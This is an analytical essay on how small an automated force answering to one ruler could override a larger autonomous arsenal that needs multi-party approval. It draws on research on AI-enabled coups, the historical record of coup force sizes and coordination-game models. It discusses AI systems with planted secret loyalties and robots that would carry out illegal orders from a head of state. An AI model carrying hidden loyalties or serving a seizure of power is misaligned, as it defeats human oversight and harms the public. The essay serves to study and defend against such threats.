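# How Small an Unchecked Automated Force Could Override a Larger Force That Needs Authorization

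## What has to be judged, and the terms for judging it

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human input once a person has activated them. A state that owns many of them must decide who may activate them, and one safeguard is to require approval from several people who do not answer to one another. Suppose a state has 10,000 such machines, which can act inside the country only when five of seven named officials approve. Its ruler wants to send them against the legislature, but only two of the officials will approve. He also has 300 machines that guard ministries and need only his approval. Whether the 300 are enough depends on what he wants to do with them and who tries to stop them.

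The 10,000 machines are a *gated arsenal*, the state's main automated force, which acts only after a set number of independent people approve. Each of those people is a *key-holder*. The *quorum* is the number who must approve, written k of n (5 of 7 in the example). The 300 machines are an *unchecked unit*, an automated force that obeys one person or a small group and needs no other approval. *Sufficient size* is the size of the smallest unchecked unit that could achieve a stated aim against a stated response.

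Much of that response depends on the *responding share*, the fraction of the gated arsenal that is approved and in action before the outcome is settled. If the key-holders release nothing in time, the share is zero and the 300 machines meet no other machines. At 3 per cent they meet 300, and at 10 per cent they meet 1,000. Equal numbers do not decide a fight, but the size of the arsenal is a poor measure of safety when so little of it may respond in time. Defenders need the same approval as the ruler to use it. Under a 5-of-7 quorum, three refusals keep the arsenal idle, so three key-holders loyal to the ruler can prevent anyone from using the 10,000 machines against him, even though they are too few to release the machines to him.

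Ordinary armed forces have no quorum of this kind and have mostly done without one, because soldiers themselves act as a rough check. A ruler who wants troops to close a parliament must pass the order through officers to the soldiers, and anyone along the way can refuse, warn the intended victims, or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, point out that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Their examples include the soldiers who often refuse to assist in coups and the American officials who in 1973 would not carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The check is unreliable, since soldiers do take part in coups, but a plotter has to reckon with it at every step, and machines that obey one person would remove it.

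### The claim to be tested

A *coup* is an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state, using force or the threat of it. Davidson and colleagues argue that control of a fraction of a state's military forces might be enough to carry one out. They note that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

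They make the point about two situations. In one, a small group uses AI to develop new autonomous weapons quickly, without human workers who might expose the project. In the other, the group takes over machines that the military has already deployed. The same reasoning would apply to a ruler who keeps a second force that needs no authorization, which is a clearer case than either.

The claim depends mostly on the condition that other forces stayed out. A few battalions were enough in those cases, so the record of past coups cannot by itself show what size would be enough for a unit that meets resistance. The claim also extends from battalions of people to collections of machines, which requires an estimate of how many machines do the work of a battalion.

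Davidson and colleagues assume AI with capabilities "far beyond" those of April 2025: systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to fully replace human soldiers. They estimate that a leading company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such systems needed as much computation as the human brain. They consider such AI plausible within five or ten years, based on the views of many researchers and industry leaders, but they also cite a 2023 survey in which the median expert forecast fell between 2047 and 2116, depending on how the question defined the goal.

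A unit of 300 machines does not need all of this. The robots must be able to do a soldier's work, or the ruler will still need soldiers. Superhuman planning might make an even smaller unit sufficient, but a ruler with a general staff could manage without it. For the human check, the most important assumption is that AI also takes over maintenance, programming and supply. Until it does, the unit still depends on technicians who can refuse to help or tell others, so people can check it in practice even if its formal rules require no authorization.

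Auditors should worry more about the opposite error, which is to count a machine as part of the gated arsenal when it obeys someone else. Davidson and colleagues say an AI system has a secret loyalty when it appears to work for the institution that owns it but furthers another person's interests. In 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing, but they expected advances in AI to make it much easier. Machines with secret loyalties belong in the unchecked unit's count, even if the inventory lists them as gated.

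### Three aims, three sizes

Taking the seat of government is the smallest of the tasks a ruler or plotter might give such a unit. The unit would face only the guards already there and whoever arrives before the takeover is over, so the size of the country hardly matters.

Holding the seat of government against the rest of the armed forces is harder than taking it, because those forces now have time to organize. Key-holders can meet, a larger share of the force can respond, and human units can pick a side. The sufficient size therefore grows with the size of the force that responds. If no one responds, the force that took the capital may be enough to hold it.

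The force needed to rule an unwilling population depends on the population's size. The usual measure is the *force ratio*, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. In a country of 10 million people, 300 machines come to 0.03 per 1,000, if one machine counts as one person. The whole gated arsenal of 10,000 would come to 1 per 1,000. So a unit that is ample for a few buildings in the capital may be far too small to repress a whole country. People can also resist without force, by striking and refusing to cooperate, but Davidson and colleagues warn that this might also fail if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

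One success can provide the force needed for the next. A ruler who uses 300 machines to remove hostile key-holders, then fills their places, gains control of 10,000 machines, and the original unit hardly matters after that. How far this holds depends on the rules for appointing and replacing key-holders. If the ruler can fill vacancies alone, the whole project may need a force not much larger than the first step does.

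A ruler already in office starts much nearer the goal than an outsider does. He would be attempting a *self-coup*, in which a sitting ruler removes the institutions that limit him. He already occupies the seat of government, his orders look lawful until someone shows otherwise, and he can use his budget to create the second force openly. An outsider has to obtain machines, conceal them, and then persuade officials to obey a stranger.

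A second force does not look suspicious in itself, either. Rulers have long practised *counterbalancing*, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular army's command so that each can resist the other. Davidson and colleagues describe how an automated version could arise without a plot. During a crisis with a rival power, officials buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues expect military systems to face heavy scrutiny and real pressure to follow the law, so they present the scenario as a danger rather than the default. An incumbent also leaves more evidence than a conspirator, because purchases and appointments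 produce records that a legislature can demand.

### What checks exist in late 2026

The main American rule is a Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that the people who command and operate it can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association, an American organisation that follows weapons policy, observed that the department again did not clarify that phrase when it revised the directive. The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack, and the human judgment may lie in the decision to activate the weapon. Under the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without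 further operator input once activated, even if an operator can override it.

The directive requires several approvals for a type of weapon, but not for its use. Three senior officials in the Department of Defense must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. All of them serve under the president, so they are not independent in the way a quorum requires. For the use of a weapon, the directive's policy section asks those who authorise it to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but doesn't set a number of people who must agree.

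American policy therefore provides no known example of a rule requiring several parties to approve each use of autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence about other states, whose rules may differ and may be secret, so it does not show that no state has such a rule. For now, the gated arsenal is best treated as a design, like the shared authority that Davidson and colleagues recommend, rather than a force known to exist.

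The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so the classification depends partly on intent. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a critical gap in agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

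The limited scope of the 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons matters more for a ruler's second force, because an armed automated unit inside a police or intelligence agency would fall outside it. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* pointed out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and does not apply to the CIA. The clinic also found no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

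The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, and news coverage since then gives no sign of a published revision. The same memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed (Constantin 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and provide robotic systems across the military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). As of 2 December, officials were still working to set it up (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm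 up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon may not closely follow its own tenets for responsible AI, which are guidance in a memo and do not have the standing of a rule. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

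The companies that supply the AI could also act as a check, and a dispute in 2026 tested this. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused two uses: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for all lawful uses. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and that the department ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he objected to autonomous weapons because today's frontier systems are not reliable enough. That objection weakens as the systems improve, and it does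 not address whom a reliable weapon should obey.

The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under one of them, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge held that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains restrictions into Claude, and that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says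 Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On that reading, a limit that a supplier builds into a model on its own initiative can count in law as a security risk, though a limit ordered by a legislature would raise a different legal question.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged it on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would protect a supplier's freedom to refuse, much as a soldier can, but the Pentagon could still turn to a supplier that sets fewer conditions.

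## How few soldiers past coups needed

Davidson and colleagues support their remark about a few battalions with three African cases, all taken from a single page of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. According to their footnote, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon in 1963, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only 10 soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. None of these forces was as large as a battalion. The Dahomey and Ghana cases are accurate with some qualifications, but the footnote gives the wrong date and outcome for the Gabon coup.

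### Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana

French troops reversed the 1964 coup in Gabon within three days. On 17 February soldiers and gendarmes, helped by police, took the presidential palace, the post office and the radio station in the capital, Libreville. Nobody died, according to *Gabon Revolt* (1964), the first report in the news digest Facts on File. The plotters made President M'ba sign his resignation and replaced him with an old opponent. France had a garrison of only 150 men in Gabon, so it flew in several hundred more from Congo-Brazzaville and Senegal. On 19 February they attacked the rebels' camp and subdued it in five hours, killing at least 18 Gabonese soldiers. M'ba was president again the next day, according to the digest's follow-up, *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964). *The Barrel of a Gun* (First, 1970), a history of African coups, puts the French force at about 600.

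By the usual rule, the Gabon coup failed. Powell and Thyne, in the codebook for the dataset they introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), count an attempt as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Marshall, in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, likewise lists Gabon as an attempt and Dahomey as a success. In Gabon, about 150 soldiers, with some help from the police, took the main buildings of a small capital but could not hold them once 600 better-supported troops arrived.

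A secret agreement allowed Gabon to ask France for help in keeping internal order, according to the CIA's *France's African Proteges Growing More Restive*, and France kept about 28,000 troops across 11 African states. After the rescue, the French information minister said that France could not leave "a few machine-gun carriers free to seize at any time a Presidential Palace". He also disclosed that France had intervened ten times under such agreements since 1960. It is still unclear who asked for help in Gabon. The vice-president said that he had, but diplomatic sources told Facts on File that the first French troops had landed before the time he gave for his request. If they were right, the French moved before they had a formal request, which an arsenal that needs authorization could not do.

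Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* gives the same figure of 60 paratroopers for Dahomey. Their coup succeeded on 17 December 1967, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Dahomey/Benin (1960-present)*. Time's *Dahomey Sounds in the Night* put the country's army at 800 men in 1963. If the army was still that size four years later, the 60 paratroopers were 7.5 per cent of it.

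The army does not seem to have wanted to defend the president against the 60 paratroopers. Soglo was a general who had taken power by force, and he was using soldiers against strikers. Baynham writes that Major Maurice Kouandété, who disliked this work, decided to turn his units on Soglo instead. Soglo's chief of staff then became head of state. By First's count, the coup was the army's third intervention in four years, so officers had good reason to expect it to succeed.

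Ghana is the most extreme of the three cases. In *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a newspaper dispatch from January 1982, Meredith and Duodu describe how eight former soldiers, dismissed from the army for bad behaviour, seized three armoured cars after a dance at Burma Camp, a base outside the capital, Accra. They drove around the camp calling for support but got little response at first. They shot dead an officer who argued with them. It took several hours for word to spread that Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer who had ruled the country in 1979, was behind the coup. The men of the camp then joined in, and troops seized the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station.

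A garrison therefore completed a coup that eight men had started. *Talking Drums* (1983) also gives the number as "about eight men" and blames President Hilla Limann, who could not mobilise the armed forces against them. Those forces were small, with about three battalions in 1979. Meredith and Duodu report that someone told Limann the date of the coup a few days before Christmas and that he made no special preparations. CIA's *Ghana* (1982), written four weeks after the coup, is more cautious about how much support Rawlings had. It mentions retired soldiers and a small group of enlisted men who rallied soon after the start, and describes most of the military as apathetic. On either account, the difference between eight participants and ten hardly matters, because the figure leaves out everyone who joined later or chose to do nothing.

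### Larger forces and later attempts

Baynham observed that African coups had usually involved only a few hundred troops. In Ghana in February 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah. The police cooperated, so the plotters had more than 500 armed people on their side. In the Congo in September 1960, Joseph Mobutu took the capital with 200 men. First adds that four days earlier the United Nations had given him five million francs to pay the army, money that may have helped him as much as the 200 men did.

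Sierra Leone's 1968 coup resembles Ghana's 1981 coup. In First's account, perhaps a dozen men, mostly privates, struck at two barracks at once. Their movement then announced that it had arrested the entire officer corps. A dozen people could hardly have done that alone, and First describes an army angry about pay and conditions, so the dozen probably began the coup and others joined them.

In Sudan in 1958 the number was much larger. The commander-in-chief moved 4,000 troops into the capital, and by the morning parliament was due to reassemble, the country was under military rule. But he had no opponent to overcome. First concludes that the prime minister, who was losing control of his coalition, had himself called on the army. The 4,000 shows how many troops a commander could order into the city, and a much smaller number might have been enough. The new rulers left the prime minister out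 of their government and later imprisoned him.

In Turkey, which has a much larger army, part of the armed forces tried to seize power on the night of 15 July 2016, using tanks, helicopters and fighter aircraft. Turkey's General Staff later counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5 per cent of armed forces personnel, including some 1,200 cadets and 1,700 conscripts. Loyal units, armed police and large crowds resisted them, and the attempt had collapsed by the following day. The count comes from one side of the conflict, but if it is roughly right, the failed attempt involved a far larger force than any of those above.

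Two recent African attempts also failed, both with foreign forces on the government's side. In early December 2025, soldiers tried to topple President Patrice Talon of Benin. ADF Magazine reported that Nigerian jets, at Talon's request, attacked soldiers holding out at the television station and at a base near the airport, and that four West African states sent troops. According to *Benin's failed coup* in The African Mirror, no other coup in the region since 2020 had drawn a military response from neighbours.

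In Niger, gunfire began at about 1 a.m. on 29 August 2026 around the presidential palace, the airport and an air base in the capital, Niamey. State television went off the air for just over an hour. The presidential guard retook the base in the early evening with help from Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force headquartered there, according to allAfrica's *Au pays* (2026). The Russians flew drones and joined the fighting. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) quotes state media as referring to "hundreds of disaffected soldiers".

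Those soldiers may have mutinied over conditions rather than to take power. Their demands were still unknown when the fighting ended. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), by the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, treats the episode as an apparent attempt to seize power. He notes that the participants included frontline soldiers from the south-west, where insurgents have inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses.

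Foreign troops affect any estimate of how large a force a coup needs, because they add to the response but aren't counted among the country's own forces. But in Benin and Niger, they came because the government in office asked for them. A ruler who attempts a self-coup may be able to make the same request himself, or at least delay anyone who wants to call in foreign troops against him.

### South Korea, December 2024

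South Korea's failed self-coup is the most useful recent case for judging coups by incumbents, because the plotter was the elected president of a rich democracy with about 500,000 people in its armed forces. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree soon banned political activity, including by the legislature, the National Assembly. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demands that. The Assembly has 300 members, so the attempt depended on whether soldiers and police could keep the number voting to lift martial law below 151.

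According to prosecutors, the plotters mobilised 1,605 soldiers and about 3,144 police officers that night. Some of the soldiers went to offices of the National Election Commission rather than to the Assembly. The Assembly's secretary-general said the next day that about 280 soldiers had entered its grounds, about 230 by helicopter and about 50 over the fence. The 1,605 soldiers were 0.3 per cent of the armed forces, and the 280 were less than 0.1 per cent.

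The first helicopters landed at about 11:48 p.m., 80 minutes after the president's address. An officer at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul had delayed them by about 40 minutes, withholding clearance because he did not know the purpose of the flight. Police meanwhile closed the gates, opened them for a time and closed them again, and some legislators climbed the fence. Soldiers broke windows to get into the main building at about half past midnight. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., roughly two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators present voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The soldiers began to withdraw, and Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

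Many of the soldiers had avoided using force. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and bring the legislators out, which his troops never did. A colonel from the command that defends the capital testified that he had received a similar order and told the units following him to stop before they reached the Assembly. Yoon denied giving such orders, but the Constitutional Court found that he had. It also concluded that the legislators could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their tasks passively. The court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, after the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December 2024. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

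Being president made the attempt much easier to begin, because Yoon could order battalions out through a few commanders instead of recruiting them in secret. Many of the soldiers learned where they were going only on the way. His office helped him less at the chamber, where he still needed people to drag out elected legislators in front of cameras. The troops that arrived could probably have cleared the building if they had been willing to hurt people, so the failure shows that some of the soldiers Yoon sent would not do what he needed, not that 1,605 were too few. It is harder to say what would have happened after a violent success, since the rest of the army would then have had to choose a side.

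### The cases side by side

The table shows how many people acted at the start of each coup. A dash means there is no dependable figure.

| Case | Who acted | Size of armed forces | Share | Time to outcome | What other forces did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1958 | 4,000 soldiers | – | – | Overnight | No resistance; the prime minister had called on the army | Succeeded |
| Gabon, 1964 | 150 soldiers, with gendarmes and police | – | – | 3 days | Some 600 French troops attacked | Failed |
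| Ghana, 1966 | 500 soldiers, with police | 10,000 | 5% | Within a day | Police cooperated | Succeeded |
| Dahomey, 1967 | 60 soldiers | 800 (in 1963) | 7.5% | Within a day | Chief of staff became head of state | Succeeded |
| Sierra Leone, 1968 | About 12 soldiers | – | – | – | Discontented soldiers turned on their officers | Succeeded |
| Ghana, 1981 | 8 former soldiers | About 3 battalions | Under 1% | Several hours | Stood by, then joined | Succeeded |
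| Turkey, 2016 | 8,651 personnel | About 577,000 | 1.5% | Within a day | Loyal troops, police and crowds resisted | Failed |
| South Korea, 2024 | 1,605 soldiers, with 3,144 police | About 500,000 | 0.3% | 2.5 hours to the vote, 6 to the end | Those sent held back | Failed |
| Benin, 2025 | – | – | – | Within a day | Nigerian jets attacked; neighbours sent troops | Failed |
| Niger, 2026 | "Hundreds" of soldiers | – | – | About 17 hours | Presidential guard and Russian forces attacked | Failed |

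A successful coup shows that its force was large enough against the response it met, but a smaller one might also have succeeded. The 4,000 soldiers in Sudan are therefore an upper limit on the number needed there, and probably a very loose one. A failed coup can show that its force was too small for the response it met, as the 150 men in Gabon were. But coups also fail because of bad planning or reluctant soldiers, and then the headcount is little evidence of how many soldiers were needed. Since the response differed from case to case, neither a single number from the column nor the column's average can be treated as a general requirement.

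Successes are also easier to find than failures, and a list that leaves out the small forces that lost makes a small force look more promising than it is. All three cases in the footnote by Davidson and colleagues are presented as successes, and so are the three coups Baynham uses to show how few soldiers were needed. By contrast, soldiers captured Ghana's national broadcaster in 1983 but could not remove Rawlings, according to GhanaWeb's *Why soldiers failed to overthrow J.J. Rawlings in 1983 despite capturing GBC* (2024). In January 2019 a group of soldiers took over Gabon's national broadcaster, but the authorities restored order within hours, according to BusinessLIVE's *Order has been restored, Gabonese official reassures* (2019).

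The participant counts also leave out people who helped without marching. The 500 soldiers counted in Ghana's 1966 coup do not include the police, and the eight men counted in 1981 do not include those at Burma Camp. A commander who agrees to keep his troops in barracks may help a plotter more than another hundred men would, but no headcount includes him. For an unchecked unit, the low figures in the table therefore show how few people could start a coup when others were ready to accept it.

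Plotters also choose their moment. The Gabonese soldiers of 2019 acted while the president was convalescing in Morocco, and those of 1964 acted days before an election from which M'ba had excluded his main opponents. Kouandété acted during a wave of strikes. Most attempts therefore took place when resistance looked weak, and a force of the same size might well have failed at an ordinary time. This selection bias should not reassure a legislature very much, because a ruler with an unchecked unit could choose his moment too.

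### How often attempts succeed

About half of recorded coup attempts have succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, which uses Powell and Thyne's data, counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the same data, dates those successes to 1950–2024. Adding the successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and the failed ones in Benin and Niger would bring the count to 247 of 495 and leave the rate unchanged.

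That update is provisional, because when Powell and Thyne added Niger to their data on 29 August 2026, they said larger changes in the coming weeks would lead to "substantial revisions". Other counts already differ. *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, an Institute for Advanced Study essay from some years ago, counted around 530 coups and attempts since 1950, though it also gave a success rate of roughly half for the 1970s.

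Success rates varied widely between countries. In the figures from *Coups and regimes*, Haiti had 9 successes in 13 attempts and Thailand 8 in 12, while Argentina had 7 in 20 and Venezuela none in 13. Attempts are also rare, averaging about one per country every 25 years since 1950. The overall success rate of one half covers only plotters who came into the open, so it isn't the chance that any particular government will fall.

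The true success rate is probably below one half, because the data miss some failures. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, which leaves out plots that the authorities discover in time. Some overt failures may be missing as well. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) includes an appendix section on failed attempts not found in the Powell and Thyne data. Successful coups are harder to miss because the new government announces that it has taken power.

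The published list has two further limits that matter more for judging an unchecked unit. It records whether each attempt succeeded but not how many people took part, so nobody can use it to calculate how the chance of success rises with the size of the force. It also leaves out self-coups, because it covers only attempts to unseat the sitting executive, so an auditor cannot apply the figure of one half to a president in Yoon's position.

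### What range the record supports

In the successful cases in the table, the people who acted first numbered from 8 to 4,000. Where the size of the armed forces is known, they made up between less than 1 per cent and about 7.5 per cent of the total. The failures overlap with this range, and the largest force in the table lost. The cases show only that a few hundred people, and sometimes far fewer, have been enough to take power when the rest of the armed forces accepted it or did not react in time. Several thousand have been too few against organised resistance.

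If each of the ruler's 300 machines could do the work of one soldier, they would outnumber the people who started three of the five successful coups in the table. That is reason enough for a legislature to treat them as a possible threat to the seat of government. But the French force that reversed the coup in Gabon was twice as large.

This range does not predict how many soldiers a coup in a large democracy would need. Most of the small successful forces acted in new and poor states with small armies, where a palace, a radio station and one or two barracks held most of what a government could use to defend itself. Later coups have also mostly occurred in less developed states. The Institute for Advanced Study's essay counted 29 coups and attempts from 2010 onwards, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations ranking of human development. A larger state usually has more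 centres of command, and often has provincial governments and police forces that do not depend on the capital. For an army of a million, 5 per cent, or 50,000 soldiers, is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a coup would need, and Ghana's eight men do not show that it would need almost none.

South Korea is the closest case here to a large democracy, and it is a single failed coup. Davidson and colleagues argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is the main reason, the lack of successful coups offers little reassurance once machines replace the soldiers. If the main obstacle is the number of institutions and armed bodies that a plotter would have to overcome, much of it would remain. The headcounts don't show which obstacle matters more, because every force that tried to take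 power in these cases consisted of people.

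## Why so few were enough, and whether machines change the reason

If the rest of the army stood aside in these coups because soldiers expected the plotters to win, the plotters needed only enough force to look like winners, which may be far less than defeating everyone would have taken. Machines in an arsenal that needs authorization don't stand aside or switch sides based on who seems likely to win, which could either help or hurt a ruler with an unchecked unit.

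### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compared three explanations of why coups succeed, using 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he studied seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 most closely and also examined the Soviet attempt of 1991.

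Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reviews a book in which Singh argues that both sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to govern it, so they are reluctant to use much force and usually surrender or flee once they start losing. If so, counting each side's weapons is a poor way to predict the result. Singh is objecting to the view that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger and more skilful side wins. Orbach associates that view with Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known study of coups in the form of a handbook.

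Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed in a coup. They said they considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers, and both led them to the side more likely to win. This is evidence against the view that a coup is like an election, in which officers back the side they agree with and popular plotters do better than unpopular ones. The interviews do not rule politics out, because an officer looking back may prefer to call himself prudent rather than partisan.

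Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and has to guess what that will be. An officer may join plotters he dislikes, or even the losing side, if he expects most of his colleagues to do the same. This would explain how a few unpopular soldiers can take over a state, and why so many plotters have announced on the radio that they had already won.

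### A game between two commanders

Suppose commanders A and B each lead a brigade that has no part in the plot. Each must decide whether to stay with the government or join the coup without knowing what the other will do. If they choose the same side, that side wins. If they split, their soldiers fight each other and both commanders lose everything. The numbers show how much each commander values the outcome, with A's value first.

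| | B stays with the government | B joins the coup |
|---|---|---|
| A stays with the government | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A joins the coup | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both commanders prefer the government. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both stay with it and 2 if both join the coup. In either case, a commander who switches alone gets 0, so neither wants to, and both outcomes are stable.

Their beliefs about each other decide which outcome they reach. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will join the coup. Joining is worth 2p to A on average, and staying is worth 3(1 − p), so A joins if p is above 0.6. B's actual wishes are not part of this calculation. If A's estimate rises from 50 to 70 per cent, A switches to the coup while still preferring the government.

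Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that Singh used a version called the battle of the sexes, in which the players disagree about which shared outcome is better. If B valued a joint coup at 3 and joint loyalty at 2, he would join once he thought A was more than 40 per cent likely to join. Sympathy for the plotters lowers this threshold, but B still has to think A is likely enough to join.

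*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) extends the idea to many possible participants. In its model, a coup succeeds if the share of people who join is at least as large as the regime's strength. A regime of strength 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with a strength above 1 survives even if everybody does. Each person who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, so people join when they think the chance of success is above k/(b + k). With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, this threshold is again 60 per cent.

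Each person in this model has a slightly different private estimate of the regime's strength. If those estimates are accurate enough, the only possible outcome is that everyone whose estimate falls below a certain level joins and everyone else stays out. As the estimates become almost exact, the equations imply that the regime falls if its strength is no more than b/(b + k), which is 0.4 here. With that threshold, a government would lose power if the desertion of 30 per cent of its officers were enough to topple it, but not if it could survive the loss of half.

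These thresholds illustrate the mechanism and should not be used as forecasts. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to the model's predictions about which outcome people choose. In another experiment they cite, people's behaviour often fitted a simpler model, in which each person reasons only a few steps ahead about the others.

### Why generals succeed more often

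Singh found that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leader. He sorted attempts into three groups: those from the top of the army, usually led by generals; those from the middle, led by majors and colonels who command the fighting units; and those from the bottom, led by captains, junior officers and enlisted men. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that of the 471 attempts he studied, 238 succeeded and 197 came from the middle or the bottom.

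Albrecht and colleagues found a similar gap in their data on 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017, but they divided plotters by political position rather than rank. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a junta, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, compared with 29 per cent for all other officers. Rank often doesn't match political position, since 49 of the coups by officers outside the elite had a general among the plotters and 40 of the coups by elite officers had none.

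If coups were simply battles, colonels should do well, because they lead the units that fight. Generals have contacts, authority and the power to call meetings, so they can more easily convince others that the matter is settled. But a general can also order more units into the street, as Sutton (2016) objects in a review of Singh's *Seizing Power*. Sutton adds that Singh's statistical case depends on only two correlations, with rank and with the outcomes of past coups.

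A ruler attempting a self-coup has the contacts, the authority and the power to give orders, so he has an advantage whichever explanation is right. But the 76.4 per cent figure does not apply to him, because Albrecht and colleagues counted only officers' attempts to replace the person in office.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance in Moscow. The plotters gave up within days, although Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge that all the high-level officers supported the attempt. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, the plotters also had much more power than Yeltsin's supporters.

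Singh argues that Yeltsin's side won by persuading the public, the army and the politicians that the plotters were feeble old men and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. Orbach calls this a campaign of misinformation, so the claims did not have to be accurate to work. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would not obey them, and they cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

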